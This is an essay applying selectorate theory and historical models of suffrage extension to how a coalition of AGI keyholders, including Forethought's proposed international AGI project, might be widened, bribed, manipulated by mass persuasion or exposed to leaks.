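| 500 | 999 | 33% | 27% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 9,999 | 84% | 83% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A leader who depends on fifty supporters instead of five spends ten times as much on public goods, but that is still only 2% of the budget, and she keeps 94% instead of 96%. She has to spend heavily only when her supporters have little to lose by deserting her. In a coalition of five, a deserter can expect to lose about 42% of a loyal supporter's future benefits. In a coalition of fifty the loss is 33%, so she can still buy their loyalty for little. In a coalition of 5,000, whose members receive almost nothing but public goods, the loss is 1%.

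Cheaper public goods would change these results. If AGI cut their price, p, from 100 to 5, moving from five supporters to fifty would raise the leader's total spending from 11% to 51% of her budget, and her spending on public goods from 6% to 46%. The price of public goods might therefore determine whether a council of fifty does a great deal for outsiders or very little.

### Who would want a wider coalition

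When the size of the selectorate is fixed, a leader never gains from needing more supporters. In the table, she keeps 957 of her 1,000 when she needs five people and 156 when she needs 5,000. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders most prefer a small coalition and a huge selectorate, which in practice means universal suffrage with rigged elections. The equivalent for an AGI project is a handful of keys and thousands of officials eligible to hold them. Outsiders, by contrast, receive only public goods, so they gain whenever the leader needs support from a larger share of the selectorate.

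Each newcomer to the coalition dilutes existing members' private rewards, but a larger coalition also weakens the loyalty norm and forces the leader to spend more. In the 2002 model, dilution has the larger effect at first and the extra spending does later, so members' benefit falls and then rises as the coalition grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues apply this to monarchies. A king and a small court both want to keep the court small, but once it has grown past a certain size, courtiers, unlike the king, gain from further growth.

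In the worked example, each member's benefit is lowest, at 1.4, when the coalition has about 70 members. It returns to 3.0, the benefit in a coalition of five, at about 7,900 members, and reaches only 3.2 even in an enormous coalition. The original five would therefore eventually gain about 5% per round by expanding. But given how they discount the future, they would lose more in a single round at fifty members along the way than all the later gains are worth. They would also have to trust that they would keep their places.

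The size of the final gain depends heavily on the benefit function. With the logarithmic function used earlier, a member's benefit is 1.3 in a coalition of five, 0.8 in a coalition of fifty and 2.4 in a coalition of 5,000, so the original five would nearly double their benefit by moving to a mass coalition. With both functions, the benefit falls before it rises. A small circle therefore has reason to resist admitting the first few new members, even where it would gain a lot from admitting the last ones. Reformers might do better to propose one large expansion than to add keyholders one at a time.

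This argument requires a leader whose surplus the members can share. A self-interested council without a leader would oppose every expansion, large or small.

### Why elites extended the vote

Ruling elites have given the vote to millions of people, sometimes without a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden did this mainly because they feared revolution. An elite could try to calm the poor with money instead, but the danger of revolt comes and goes, and the poor expect the payments to stop once it has passed. The vote gives them a lasting way to insist on redistribution.

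Suppose that poor people receive 10 a year, would receive 20 a year if the elite shared its income, and would receive 16 every year after a revolution. With a discount factor of 0.9, a revolution is worth 160 to them and permanent democracy is worth 200. If the elite shares its income only in years when a revolution is possible, and each future year has a probability q of being such a year, then under Acemoglu and Robinson's equations this policy is worth 110 + 90q to the poor.

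The payments are therefore enough to prevent a revolution only if q is above 56%. An elite under constant threat can keep power by paying the poor, who know it will have to go on paying, but an elite that is threatened only occasionally has to give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without democratising, while Britain and France extended the vote. In their model, a partial extension makes the promise of future payments more believable only if it gives the poor a majority.

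The British evidence for this account is fairly good, though its strength is disputed. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Swing riots were a wave of unrest between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the seats that pro-reform politicians won in 1831, and concluded that the violence gave the reform-friendly Whigs their majority.

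In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) objects that this conclusion depends on statistical estimates two to five times as large as those from a simple regression. He attributes the gap to a method that overlooks how unevenly the riots affected different places. But other cases support the general idea. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues argue that credible threats of revolution led to pre-emptive reform in Africa as well as in nineteenth-century Europe.

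An elite may also widen the vote for its own benefit. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) show in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* how this could happen without any threat. In their simplest example, 100 citizens have one coin each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. A public good that costs all 100 coins would be worth 3 coins to every citizen. A party that promises the public good will lose to a rival who promises slightly more than 3 coins to each of 33 voters, because 33 is a majority of 50. The other 17 voters get nothing. If all 100 citizens can vote, 33 is no longer a majority, so both parties promise the public good, and every member of the old elite gets a benefit worth 3 coins.

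In the fuller model, the elite is divided over extending the vote, because the elite voters whom parties court with favours lose from it. A majority of the elite supports an extension if public goods are valuable enough, and that majority prefers a large extension to a small one. If there are no useful public goods and politics consists only of dividing money, the whole elite opposes any extension.

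Lizzeri and Persico note that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and that cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Epidemics that began in the poor east of London spread to the rich west, so middle-class voters needed sewers and clean water for everyone. Local governments paid for much of this, and their share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which we would not expect if reform had mainly transferred money to the poor.

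Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise a later period, when taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927 and inequality fell. The wider European evidence is inconclusive. Aidt finds in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that between 1820 and 1913 government revenue per head first fell and then rose as the franchise widened, but that the relationship may not be causal. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear and self-interest could have worked together.

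### Would either motive survive AGI?

The elite would have less reason to fear revolution if machines could put down any revolt. In the example above, if automated police reduced the value of a revolution to less than 10 a year, the poor would not rebel even if they received nothing, so the elite would not need to offer them money or votes. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AGI could entrench authoritarian rule through surveillance. They also consider the opposite danger, that powerful AI spreads quickly to groups outside the state and makes countries hard to govern. In that case, rulers might have more to fear from the public than they do today.

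The threat of revolt would probably be greatest before a government had automated its army and police. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people should use that period to demand a lasting share of control instead of payments. But their model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back, which has not always been true. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. An elite with its own automated army could cancel voting rights more easily than the French elite did, so a right to vote on AGI would need to be protected by keys that the elite could not bypass.

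An elite's own demand for public goods is more likely to survive, because it does not depend on people outside the elite having any power. Engineered pandemics or badly controlled AI systems might threaten keyholders as cholera threatened the London middle class. Keyholders who missed out on a leader's favours would also still have reason to want a system that made favours less effective.

However, AGI would weaken this motive. Industrialists supported public education partly because they needed educated workers, a need that AGI would remove. Keyholders might buy private protection from dangers that nineteenth-century merchants could escape only by cleaning up the whole city. New voters would also cost more to include. In Lizzeri and Persico's main model, the people who gain the vote are less responsive to offers of money than the existing elite, but people who had lost their wages to AI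 would probably respond strongly to such offers, and there would be billions of them.

### Keyholders who answer to voters

Suppose a council of AGI keyholders decides to become more representative. It could add more senior officials and company founders, or it could give keys to people whom large constituencies can dismiss. Each extra official raises W by one, and a leader can win that person's support with a private reward, such as shares in a new company. An elected minister is harder to win over this way, because the shares are of limited use to her if accepting them makes her lose the next election.

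If five ministers hold the necessary keys and each needs 1,000 supporters at home to stay in office, the project's leader may in effect have to satisfy 5,000 people. In the worked example, this raises spending on public goods from 0.2% of the budget to 83% with the same number of keys. Increasing the number of necessary keyholders from five to fifty within a single elite raises it only to 2%.

The figure of 83% is an upper limit. Voters judge a minister on many issues, and AGI may not be the most important to them. They can punish a bad decision only if they learn about it and it is still reversible at the next election. A minister who plans to retire may prefer the shares. Ministers would also have reason to seek club goods for their own voters.

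### Inside and outside a coalition of democracies

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project gives keys to nine governments that voters can dismiss. Forethought recommends weighting countries' votes and fixing the weights in advance. If voting power depended on population, a country might seize control after AGI by creating digital citizens or raising children with artificial wombs and robots. If every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. However, fixed weights could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

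With 52% of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as central to the plan, in which the United States runs the project day to day and other countries have real influence over a few decisions.

Those few important decisions include what values and instructions developers train into the AI, whether to release a model's weights, and when to deploy it. Each needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. If the other eight founders divided their 15% of the votes equally, the United States and five of them would have only 61%, so they would also need all three remaining founders or some of the other member countries. No group could reach even a simple majority without the United States.

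The project therefore has to satisfy different people for different decisions. For everyday matters, it has to satisfy the supporters an American president needs at home. This is a large coalition by the standards of the worked examples, and much better for the public than five officials who answer to nobody. Dutch or Japanese voters have some influence over whether the project deploys a new model, but little over how it spends its money from week to week.

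The founding countries have roughly a tenth of the world's population and would hold 67% of the equity. Forethought acknowledges that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept anything much broader. Other countries that agree not to train advanced models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, with half divided equally among countries and half by population.

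Forethought gives another reason for not starting with a global democracy, based on how many moral viewpoints have a voice. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

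However, the number of orders of magnitude by which the coalition grows is a poor guide to who benefits. If the members provide club goods, a person in Lagos gains nothing when the coalition grows from one American to 100 million, but gains a great deal when it grows to include Nigeria. Most of the people whom the coalition could otherwise exclude join in the last order of magnitude.

Outsiders have some leverage while the project is under way because they could steal model weights, rush to build unsafe systems of their own or attack data centres. Forethought wants them to benefit from the project partly so that they don't do these things. That leverage might disappear once the project had built AGI and could defend itself. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier. This leaves time to design better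 institutions with AGI's help, but outsiders might have to negotiate the permanent arrangement when they were weakest. They would be safer if the interim treaty gave them benefits that the members could not later withdraw.

### Coalitions that are wide only on paper

A leader who dislikes a large coalition can try to keep the appearance of one while avoiding its constraints. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, so the selectorate was large, but a Prussian oligarchy still governed. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how landlords controlled the rural vote, people voted aloud, and parliament could not appoint ministers.

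The simplest method is to fill the coalition with dependents. Suppose the leader of an AGI project needs the support of 50 of 99 keyholders and has appointed 45 who owe her their careers. She then has to persuade only five more, and they can be any five of the other 54. This is another reason for a charter to prevent her from controlling appointments and dismissals.

The leader could also bribe keyholders secretly. In the example of five ministers with 1,000 supporters each, satisfying all the supporters costs her 844 of her 1,000, but satisfying only the ministers, as in a coalition of five, would cost 43. Bribing the ministers would save her about 800, so she would be strongly tempted and could afford to offer much larger bribes. A company leader might do the same. Forethought warns that the chief executive of a private AGI project could collude with the board and the largest shareholders,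 or ignore them once the company had AGI.

Secret ballots help prevent bribery in mass elections because a buyer cannot check how people voted. But keyholders who represent constituencies need to publish their votes so that their constituents can hold them to account, and this also lets anyone who paid for a vote check how the keyholder voted. A charter would therefore have to require keyholders to disclose their income and assets as well as their votes, and someone outside the leader's control would have to check these disclosures.

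Cheap mass persuasion could make even an honest election less of a constraint. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. In each period, events determine which of two policies the elite prefers. Opinion changes slowly, and large shifts are disproportionately expensive.

In Kunievsky's model, whenever an elite shifts public opinion, it shifts it towards an even split. Suppose that a shift of d percentage points takes d² units of resources. If 70% of people support a policy that the elite wants to drop, the elite must shift opinion by 20 points, which takes 400 units. If 55% support it, the shift takes only 25 units. A divided public is therefore easier to steer when the elite changes its mind, and society becomes divided sooner when persuasion takes fewer resources.

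Competition between elites can change this result. In Kunievsky's model, when two opposed elites alternate in power, each has some reason to push public opinion well to its own side, so that the shift is harder for its rival to reverse. Better persuasion technology can then increase or reduce polarisation. Rivalry does not necessarily return control to voters, since both elites still try to shape what the public wants.

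Selectorate theory treats supporters' tastes as fixed, so it cannot represent a leader who changes them. If changing the views of 5,000 people cost 50, a leader would prefer that to spending 844 on satisfying them. The winning coalition (W) would still be 5,000 under the rules, but her incentives would resemble those of a leader with a small coalition. Kunievsky's model, which is purely theoretical, also allows for a well-meaning elite that persuades a reluctant public to accept a good policy. A selfish elite could use the same tools, and voters might find it hard to tell the two apart.

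In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes how several of these methods might combine. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups in each party choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the most generous payments wins, and people go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, of how a coalition could include every adult on paper but have very little influence over the most important decisions.

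### The costs of widening

Larger groups usually take longer to decide, and delay could be dangerous if AI were improving quickly. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, because it could let competitors catch up or lead to mistakes that allow AI systems to escape human control. But countries that pool their chips, money and staff might have a larger lead, which would give them time to slow down at critical moments. Forethought would limit delay by letting the United States make most decisions alone, but this works by reducing the number of people those decisions have to satisfy.

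More participants also make secrets harder to keep. If each keyholder's organisation had an independent 2% chance per year of leaking the model weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with five keyholders, 17% with nine and 64% with fifty. Splitting the encrypted weights reduces this risk, since a thief would need several shares. Adding constituents increases the risk of leaks less than adding keyholders does, because voters can dismiss a minister without having access to the model. But greater secrecy means voters know less about what the minister has approved.

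A wide coalition can also mistreat people outside it, for instance by choosing club goods over public ones. Outsiders might never get in if membership follows ethnic or religious lines. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that their model could treat such loyalties as affinities shared within groups, and note that strong affinities can keep a leader in office even when she provides little. A majority might then support a leader because she belonged to it, even if she neglected it as well as the minority.

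Foreigners are the largest group that even a very broad national coalition can leave out. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that rich countries already let people in poor ones starve, although preventing it would cost them comparatively little. Many of those countries are democracies whose leaders need millions of supporters. This suggests that voters in an alliance controlling AGI might insist on excellent medicine and generous incomes for themselves and still do little for people who could not vote in any member country.
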